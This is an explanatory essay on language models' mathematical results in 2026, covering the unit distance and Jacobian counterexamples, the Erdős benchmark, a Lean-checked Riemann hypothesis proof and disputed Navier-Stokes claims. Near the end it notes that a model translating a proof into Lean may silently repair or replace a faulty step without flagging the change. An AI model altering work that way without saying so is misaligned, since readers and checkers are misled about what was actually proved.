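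The search had also nearly missed it. Some earlier programs in the logs had already reversed binary digits, but none of them was an ancestor of the successful program. The earlier programs did very badly when n was not a power of 2, so their average scores were low. Ellenberg and colleagues point out that the maximum never falls as n grows, so they could have credited each program at size n with its best result at any size up to n. This would have given higher scores to the first programs that used the idea.

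## Conjectures refuted by language models in 2026

In December 2025 Tao wrote that AI tools were acquiring "artificial general cleverness" rather than general intelligence. He meant an ability to solve many kinds of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, which could involve chance, brute-force computation or tricks repeated from the training data, and might be impossible to interpret. Tao thought the tools could still succeed fairly often if strict checks filtered out the failures. He compared the effect to a magic trick, which may lose its wonder once one learns how it is done.

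Within eight months, language models refuted several well-known conjectures. These newer models started from a question and produced a formula or a proof, whereas FunSearch and AlphaEvolve needed people to set up a search space and a score for each problem.

### The unit distance conjecture

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid with spacing 1 has nearly 2n such pairs, but a finer grid can have more. The grid points (1, 8) and (4, 7) are both √65 from (0, 0), because 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² both equal 65. Changing the signs and order of these coordinates gives 16 grid points at that distance. If the grid is shrunk until √65 becomes 1, each point away from the edge has 16 neighbours at distance 1, which makes almost 8n pairs. Using 65 × 17 = 1,105 instead of 65 doubles the number of neighbours to 32, and multiplying by another new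 prime doubles it again if that prime is one more than a multiple of 4.

But each doubling requires a much larger grid, so the number of pairs grows only as n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the maximum number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in the plane with at least n^(1+ε) pairs at distance 1.

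The proof develops an idea already present in the grid. If the point (a, b) represents the complex number a + bi, the prime 5 splits into the factors 2 + i and 2 − i, whose quotient, (3 + 4i)/5, is at distance 1 from 0. Every prime that splits offers a choice between two factors, so the number of combinations doubles with each one. In a grid, more choices require more primes and therefore more points. The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system to number fields, which consist of the ordinary fractions, the roots of some polynomial, and everything one can calculate from them. In suitable fields of degree 2f, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors, so the number of choices grows exponentially with f.

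Some combinations of factors don't correspond to an actual number, and the loss from these also grows exponentially with f. Fields from an infinite "class field tower", a construction from the 1960s, keep the rate of loss fixed, and the number of choices can grow faster. The resulting numbers form a lattice in 2f dimensions, so the proof takes the lattice points in a bounded region and keeps only two coordinates of each. Both the number of points and the average number of neighbours grow exponentially with f. The average number of neighbours is therefore at least a fixed power of the number of points, which Erdős had thought impossible.

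In the simplified proof ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n would need some 5 × 10³⁶ digits before n^ε reached 2. Will Sawin, one of the nine authors, soon raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), but even then n^0.014 reaches 2 only at about 3 × 10²¹ points. A program that placed points and counted distances would have had little chance of detecting this growth. No finite set it found could have refuted the conjecture either, because the conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit.

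According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in a single attempt, and people then used OpenAI's coding assistant Codex to improve the exposition. The nine mathematicians checked the argument, and a later project formalised it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the original proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relies on.

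Most of the ingredients were old. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used splitting primes in a similar way, and Hendrik Lenstra had built error-correcting codes from the same kind of tower. The new step was to let the degree of the field grow. Alon and colleagues quote the model's working notes, which contain the observation that the best arrangements might involve algebraic numbers of enormous degree and that this could be a source of counterexamples, followed by "Number fields deserve a closer look." This is a reason for trying one direction rather than another. But the model's proof was harder than necessary, because it controlled how many different primes split, and Sawin saw that one prime is enough.

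### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map uses polynomials to calculate the coordinates of a new point from those of an old one. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches small regions. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) bends the plane without changing any area, so its determinant is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²), undoes it. The Jacobian conjecture states that another polynomial map can always undo a polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. Ludwig Kraus proposed the two-dimensional version in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller the general one in 1939. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that several mathematicians, including the well-known Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, published proofs with subtle errors.

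On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last coordinate of the image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other two coordinates are just as easy to check. Lean proofs appeared within a day, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map with a different proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

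People seem to have steered Fable very little, though the evidence is thin. In a post quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge thanks the mathematician Akhil Mathew for asking about the conjecture and Fable for working during the World Cup final, but doesn't explain how Fable found the map. Van den Essen (2026) recalls in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that it was not at all clear to him how Fable had found it, although he had worked on the problem since 1985.

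Two days after the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that such a map looks "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero for the determinant to be constant. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

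Tao's remark is about a search that doesn't exploit any structure. He begins his own explanation by multiplying a linear polynomial as + b by a quadratic cs² + ds + e. The product is a cubic with coefficients ac, ad + bc, ae + bd and be. One can't recover the factors from the cubic alone. For example, the linear factor of (s − 1)(s − 2)(s − 3) could be s − 1, s − 2 or s − 3, so three different pairs of factors have the same product. Multiplication is still reversible locally. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can tell which root belongs to the linear factor, provided that the quadratic doesn't share it.

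This operation turns five numbers into four, but the conjecture requires as many outputs as inputs, so Tao imposes two conditions. Setting ad + bc to 1 leaves three coefficients of the cubic. Setting a²e − abd + b²c to 1 ensures that the linear and quadratic factors share no root, and also rules out doubling one factor and halving the other. The five numbers then have three degrees of freedom. Tao still finds it miraculous that three freely chosen numbers describe every solution, with polynomial formulas for converting in both directions. Rewriting the multiplication in terms of these three numbers gives Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes of variables.

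The 1,329 coefficients now need no separate explanation, because a polynomial map that is reversible around every point has a Jacobian determinant that is never zero, and over the complex numbers a polynomial that is never zero must be constant.

Even a fairly crude search might have worked if it had been restricted to the right kind of map. In *Brute intelligence*, the blogger benn quotes a conversation in which Tao asked ChatGPT about a symmetry of the map. Multiplying x by λ and dividing y by λ and z by λ² multiplies the three outputs by 1/λ², 1/λ and λ. Maps of degree up to seven with this symmetry have only 26 coefficients, and only 36 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish. A computer can handle a problem of that size, although many of the maps it found could have ordinary inverses. The hard part was knowing which restriction to choose. Van den Essen also shows how very elementary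 mathematics could have led to a counterexample without AI, but he already knew that one existed.

The explanation passes the tests for structural insight used here. It replaces the 1,329 cancellations with a short argument, and it carries over to new cases. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) builds on a related geometric explanation to produce counterexamples in every dimension above two, including maps that send arbitrarily many points to one. The explanation also predicts where the construction fails. Up to symmetry, three kinds of condition could replace ad + bc = 1, and only one works. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) proves the corresponding criterion in a more general setting. The two-dimensional conjecture remains open.

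Credit for the insight is less clear. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* attributes a geometric explanation to Andy Jiang, who found it a day after Alpöge's post, also with AI. Fable may or may not have used the same idea to reach the formula.

Knowing that the Jacobian conjecture was false also helped with related problems. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) concerns a conjecture that would have implied the Jacobian conjecture. The paper's author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture had been refuted and asked whether the Gaussian Moments Conjecture might also have a small counterexample. The model found one in four variables without further help, and Claude Fable 5 then found one in three. AlphaEvolve had similarly benefited when researchers told it how large a set was possible.

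### Two results from August 2026

On 1 August OpenAI announced results on ten open problems, including the first example of a non-sofic group. A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be combined, such as the ways of rotating a cube. It is sofic if reorderings of a finite list can imitate any finite part of it as closely as desired. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, calls finding a non-sofic group one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory.

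The other result concerns the multicolour Ramsey number, which is the smallest number of points that forces a triangle with all its sides in one colour when every pair of points is joined by a line in one of k colours, however the lines are coloured. Numbering 2ᵏ points in binary and colouring each pair by the first digit in which their numbers differ avoids such triangles, because three numbers can't all differ from each other in the same binary digit. Gowers mentions a better method that uses two colours to separate five groups of points instead of four, which allows about 2.24ᵏ points. OpenAI's result shows that the Ramsey number eventually exceeds cᵏ for every constant c. Gowers had once worked on this problem and hadn't necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

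### Are language models good at counterexamples?

Gowers points out that almost all of the most famous problems language models had solved by August 2026 involved counterexamples rather than proofs. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* adds a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's, answered by a counterexample that took about a thousand lines of Lean. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains the difference by saying that a model looking for a counterexample needs only one object and can keep guessing. This explanation fits the Jacobian conjecture well, but the unit distance result needed an infinite family of point sets and a proof about all of them.

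Gowers considers it difficult even to define a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved that in every dimension there are two spaces that differ by at least a fixed fraction of the greatest possible amount. Both results can be written in the form "there is a constant such that certain objects exist for every n (or every large enough n)", yet mathematicians call Vinogradov's a theorem and Gluskin's an example. Gowers suggests that the distinction depends on what makes each problem difficult. Vinogradov's three primes have to add up to n. In Gluskin's problem n only sets the dimension, and the difficulty is in making the two spaces different, which he did by choosing shapes at random.

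The counterexamples also differed in how much they contradicted what experts expected. Few experts, if any, strongly believed that all groups were sofic, and Gowers leaned towards the answer that OpenAI found to the Ramsey problem. But most experts seemed to believe the unit distance conjecture, which may have discouraged them from looking for a counterexample.

He prefers to explain the refutations by two evident strengths of language models, wide knowledge and speed. These favour problems where the best approach is to try many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. Experts' reactions lend this some support. They were often amazed at first, then decided that a suitable person could have found the solution quite easily with the right small hint. He rejects the explanation that the models have a special affinity for statements of the form "there exists", because mathematicians look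 for things that might exist in almost every proof, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work or an intermediate property that links two others. He also notes that the models can prove difficult theorems.

Gowers lists eight ways of looking for an example. He expects models to do well at four of them: testing standard examples, picking a random object, picking a typical one, and building an object step by step to satisfy a list of easy requirements. Three others depend more on judging whether one is getting closer:

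- leaving parts of the object undecided until the proof shows what they need to be
- trying to prove the opposite and studying where the proof breaks down
- correcting a failed guess in the light of what went wrong

If the search branches too much even for a computer, people who can recognise unpromising branches early may have an advantage. Gowers calls this ability a "nose". His impression from using ChatGPT was that it didn't yet have this ability to the same degree as people. It often claimed to have reduced a problem to a narrower question, but after five such reductions there was still no obvious progress. Published proofs offer little training in this skill because they leave out the dead ends.

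His account fits the unit distance proof, which combined known constructions that few people would have thought worth combining. It is harder to test on the Jacobian conjecture because little is public about how Fable found the map. Gowers also expected his description to become outdated quickly. By September, an OpenAI model had proved, rather than refuted, three of Erdős's open conjectures. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) reports that Anthropic also published Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

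### How often the models fail

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes Tao's complaint from a lecture that year: "Successes are announced and failures are not." To measure how often models fail as well as succeed, Adamczewski and Bloom worked with the research organisation Epoch AI to build a test from Erdős's problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and seemed especially interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean.

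A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, even though Fable 5 had produced the Jacobian counterexample. At Astra's success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. These were less systematic, but they brought the total to five:

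| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and none succeeded. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. If every problem had the same chance of being solved on each attempt, six successes in six attempts on one problem and none in 172 on the others would be extremely unlikely. Astra could solve some of the problems but not most of them, and the number of attempts made much difference for only a few.

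Problem 1 is to find how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if different selections of the numbers always have different sums. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that, for any fixed fraction, the largest number can be less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

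Problem 74 illustrates Gowers's point about definitions. It concerns networks of dots joined by lines, where joined dots must have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slowly f grows, some network needs infinitely many colours even though every part of it with n dots needs only two after the removal of f(n) lines. Astra showed that if f grows slowly enough, three colours are always enough. Epoch AI describes this as a counterexample, since one particular f refutes the conjecture, but it is just as much a theorem about every network of this kind.

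The low scores partly reflect the requirement to write the proofs in Lean. With a budget of $300, a model that had found the unit distance proof probably couldn't also have written 1.2 million lines of code. The scores were also soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. More attempts with the same model had added three solutions, while a new model added many more. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI didn't work within Epoch AI's budget, but it agrees with the program search experiments in which changing the language model could matter far more than changing the search strategy.

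### Search among ideas

The best argument for calling all this search is that search explains both the successes and the failures. The models could draw on the relevant techniques, try many combinations, and work on problems whose answers could be checked reliably. Benn calls this "brute intelligence" and describes how the mathematician Dmitry Rybin disproved another conjecture with ChatGPT. Rybin opened with "You should do a breakthrough" and sent three more messages, none containing any mathematics, that told the model to continue and to deliver a complete counterexample. Benn also quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who expected AI to find any concise counterexample that people had missed because the search was tedious. Van den Essen's elementary route to the Jacobian counterexample suggests that people had missed it for this reason.

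But this argument doesn't explain why so few attempts were enough. Suppose a proof requires 20 decisions, each with ten reasonable options. Thousands of random attempts would cover practically none of the 10²⁰ possible routes. Yet OpenAI's model produced the unit distance proof in a single attempt, and Gowers thought the proof good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. Astra solved problem 74 in every attempt, and Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that it used three distinct arguments. The models must have rejected most bad options early, so they already have a good part of the "nose" that Gowers describes, which is the strongest reason to speak of insight.

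Distinguishing direct search from a trained solver removes some of the conflict between trial and error and structural insight. Probably none of these models succeeded by trying point sets or polynomials one after another. Trial and error shaped them during training, and they then searched among ideas. Tao's phrase "general cleverness" describes this fairly well, including the need for strict checking and the reliance on earlier tricks. "Ad hoc" fits less well, since both the unit distance proof and the Jacobian map turned out to rest on general constructions that mathematicians could simplify and extend.

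A good sense of direction might still come from remembering similar proofs rather than from understanding the problem. To distinguish the two, Gowers proposes withholding much of the mathematical literature from weaker models and studying which problems they can still solve. He would also be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 polynomial argument for cap sets, which used a method he had never thought of trying and for which other mathematicians quickly found new uses.

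## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about infinitely many numbers, so no single example could prove it, whereas a single map was enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had posted that map in July, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper. Several independent programs soon accepted the proof, but in early December mathematicians were still trying to understand it.

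### What the hypothesis states

The hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many there are up to any limit. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and Gauss's estimate is about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*), which is 129 too high. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which is 1,000 for a limit of a million.

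Riemann studied the primes through the zeta function, which for any s above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler had noticed that multiplying together one factor, 1/(1 − 1/pˢ), for each prime p gives the same value. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that this works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The factor for 2 equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … and the factor for 3 equals 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/9ˢ + …, so their product contains 1/12ˢ exactly once, as 1/4ˢ times 1/3ˢ.

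Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which form a plane. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part ½, which puts them on one vertical line.

Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to x. If a zero has real part β, its wave grows roughly as x^β. At x = 10³⁰, a zero with real part 0.6 could cause errors of around 10¹⁸, compared with 10¹⁵ for a zero on the line. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so a zero with real part 0.4 comes with one at 0.6.

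Computers have checked trillions of zeros and found all of them on the line, but evidence of this kind has misled people before. Gauss's formula overestimates the number of primes below every large limit anyone has checked, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the estimate is sometimes too low.

In his March 2026 interview with Patel, Tao said that mathematicians value the problem partly because they are fairly sure it needs something new. Either "a new type of mathematics has to be created", as Understanding AI quotes him, or somebody has to connect two previously unconnected areas. In mid-October, 35 days before the proof came, he still thought that a proof needed something beyond current AI and might come around 2050, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

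### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for counting the solutions of equations modulo a prime p. For example, y² = x³ + 1 has 11 solutions modulo 7. The number of solutions is always close to p, and for this equation the difference never exceeds 2√p, which is about 5.3 when p = 7. Such bounds are the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for these equations.

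Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every value of x he wanted to count, as (x − 1)³ has a zero repeated three times at x = 1. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each value of x counts M times, there can be at most d/M such values. In a typical case, the count then exceeds its expected size by at most about M + p/M, ignoring constant factors. For p near 10,000, this bound is about 10,000 when M = 1, 1,010 when M = 10 and 200 when M = 100, and it grows again for larger M. The best M is therefore about √p, which keeps the excess to at most the order of √p.

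The obstacle was that whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. A repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative, and one can't differentiate a whole number. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), the decisive idea was to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, each of which converts a highly symmetric function of one kind into one with different symmetries. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting how long the chain should be. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain needs about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million. This length matches the best number of repeats in Stepanov's method.

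Alpöge describes the collaboration in a four-page note. He had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. He wanted to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided the search to a situation where they might work for the actual problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports his caveat that his account of the parts where Claude was the expert partly paraphrases a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". The note is the only detailed account of the work, so it's hard to say how many failed approaches his guidance prevented.

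Reports differ on how long the work took. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* gives six weeks, citing the BBC. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta Magazine's *A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis* as describing months of repeated work guided by an expert. Both may be right, since the timeline in the note runs from 6 October to 16 November, but Alpöge also mentions working with Claude in the months before.

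### How the argument works

The proof has one very hard step and two more that derive the Riemann hypothesis from it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes all three. The hard step bounds certain sums over primes and their powers. Each power n of a prime p, up to a limit y, contributes log p × (y/n − 1). For y = 10, the contributions of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 add up to 9.11. The formula y log y − 1.577y gives an expected total of 7.25, so the difference is 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, this difference always stays within about 0.046√y of 1.84.

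The proof requires much less. It shows that combinations of such differences stay below a power of y only slightly larger than √y on certain intervals from Y to Y^(3/2). The proof needs such intervals to exist for arbitrarily large Y, and they do.

An upper limit is enough because waves go up as well as down. A zero to the right of the line would produce a wave that eventually rises above the limit, and if Y is large, each stretch is long enough to contain many of the wave's peaks. The limit therefore rules out zeros to the right of the line, and by symmetry there are none to the left. (The full argument also has to show that the waves of different zeros don't cancel.)

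The limit itself seems to come from a conflict between divisibility and size. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes this as a central idea in a 15-step outline by the number theorist Michael Rubinstein, which links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions. A whole number divisible by 2⁴⁰ is either 0 or at least about 1.1 trillion in size, so showing that it is smaller than a trillion proves that it is 0. Divisibility by a high power of a prime can thus play the same role for whole numbers that repeated zeros play for polynomials.

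According to Torres, Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on arithmetic geometry and much of the Langlands program, a network of conjectures linking number theory to symmetry. Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. So Tao may have been right in March that the problem needed a new connection, though his later estimate of the date was far off. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Hector Pasten, who told Scientific American that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

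### What the checks established

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? The communities behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, answered all four in the proof's favour within a day. They declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026).

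The easiest way to cheat would have been through the statement of the theorem. Someone could have defined the zeta function differently deep inside the 17 million lines, so that the final theorem looked right but meant something trivial. But Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described long before. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.

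To rule out bugs in Lean, volunteers checked the proof with several versions of its kernel, the small program that checks each logical step. Different people wrote these versions in different programming languages, so they are unlikely to share a bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Two of the versions also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound. The full statement, reprinted in ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), adds that the checks ran on an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original could not affect.

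Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an independent kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems rely on, and that those theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. He ran the check with Claude Code, which is also an Anthropic product, but the kernels are ordinary programs. Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran them separately and got the same result.

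Maier reports that the proof, combined with earlier formal work, gives Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis and can be checked by hand for individual numbers. It states that the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × log log n. The divisors of 5,040 itself add up to 19,344, slightly more than the limit of about 19,237 that the formula gives.

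Alpöge also proved the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study the primes in a sequence such as 1, 5, 9, 13, …, as they use the zeta function to study all primes. Mathematicians often use the same name for claims about much wider families of L-functions, which the proof doesn't cover.

The checks also do not explain why the hypothesis is true. Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta, "The object of mathematics as the rest of science is really the question 'why?'", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Scott Aaronson expected the result to stand but predicted, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that distilling its ideas would take years.

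### From 17 million lines to a readable account

Much of the original proof's length was unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five theorems, and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein reported the next day that the short version had passed all his checks, including those run by six kernels.

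Volunteers had already tried to shrink the original by deleting code that the final theorems don't use, but this removed at most about 8 per cent and the result never compiled, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Sernau instead replaced definitions with their full contents until he had one long, flat argument. He looked for steps to simplify, including steps that had been in different files, and then grouped the result into definitions again. Some parts needed a new argument. This is trial and error with a near-perfect verifier, since Lean can confirm after every change that the proof still works. The method doesn't require understanding the whole proof, and ITHome reports that no mathematician had read the shorter version from beginning to end.

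Nobody knows how long a written version would be. Alpöge's note mentioned a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure, but he later said he had been joking, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). ITHome's estimate that the short version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages is unreliable because it relies on the same figure.

The readable accounts so far are incomplete or unreviewed. Rubinstein's 265-page draft of 22 November, written with three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from the limit on the sums over primes, but it reduces that limit to 13 further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), from 2 December, gives a much shorter derivation that also leaves out the arithmetic estimate it needs. Both therefore explain only the easier steps. Root.cz also mentions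 accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the work on them, and no independent person has fully reviewed either.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the problem. It requires that a proof appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept the proof, which they may do well before they understand it.

### Masullo's draft

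Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had been working on a different proof for almost 12 years. He used no AI, partly because he did not trust AI companies' systems with his ideas. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Masullo's 940-page draft hours after Alpöge's announcement, a year earlier than planned. Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate and had been reading the draft for months, called it credible and without major gaps, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

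Masullo himself said the draft was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination". Mathematicians were still working through it in late November. If the problems can be fixed, the draft could offer an explanation that people can follow from start to finish, but for now its argument is incomplete and it has no Lean certificate.

### Guided work and single prompts

Claude had already tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August. Scientific American reports that it tried 650 ideas that did not work and had 60 copies of itself examine them, while the people involved gave almost no guidance and mostly told it to keep going. The attempt produced a new result about the share of zeros that lie on the critical line, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product of the request. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, saw "no pathway" from such approaches to the full hypothesis.

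OpenAI also produced the results it released on 6 October with little guidance. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, while Quanta counts 377, most of them from a single prompt. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros close to the right-hand edge of the strip where they can occur. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford called that proof "a colossal shock" and the proof of the full hypothesis several orders of magnitude more shocking. Buzzard noted in November that nobody had yet run his tests on many of the October results.

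The three efforts differed in more than expert guidance, so guidance may not fully explain the success in November. Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge did not say which version of Claude he used, and it may have been better than the one from August. His timeline also begins with a Stepanov-style argument that OpenAI had announced on 6 October, according to Mowshowitz. If so, the guided proof started partly from work done with hardly any human direction.

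The October results were also selected from many attempts, so the model may have solved only the problems that happened to suit it. This is much less plausible for the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, pointed out that people had often named this problem in advance as a warning sign.

### The Navier–Stokes claims

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Institute's problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed. A breakdown under a smooth outside force counts as an answer. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found such a breakdown. On the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted breakdown results for related equations. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of their approach. Scientific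 American reports that OpenAI denied this.

A Lean proof accompanied OpenAI's result, but whether it matches the written proof is disputed. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that it doesn't, as Torres reports. A model that translates a written argument into Lean may repair or replace a faulty step without flagging the change, so the theorem can be true even though the written proof is wrong. The same problem can arise in the other direction, when an AI writes an explanation of the Riemann proof from its code, because checking the code does not check the explanation.

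On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger result, a breakdown without any outside force. Tao called the written proof readable but incomplete. He considered their companion proof for the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids, the easiest of the day's three results for people to read and the Riemann proof the hardest.

### What followed two earlier computer proofs

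The proof of the four-colour theorem drew similar complaints. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. A smallest map that needed five colours could not contain a country with only three neighbours, because one could remove that country, colour the rest with four colours and then give it a colour its neighbours don't use. Appel and Haken found more than 1,800 arrangements of countries that are impossible in such a map for similar but much more complicated reasons. They also showed that every map contains at least one of these arrangements. A computer took over a thousand hours to check them.

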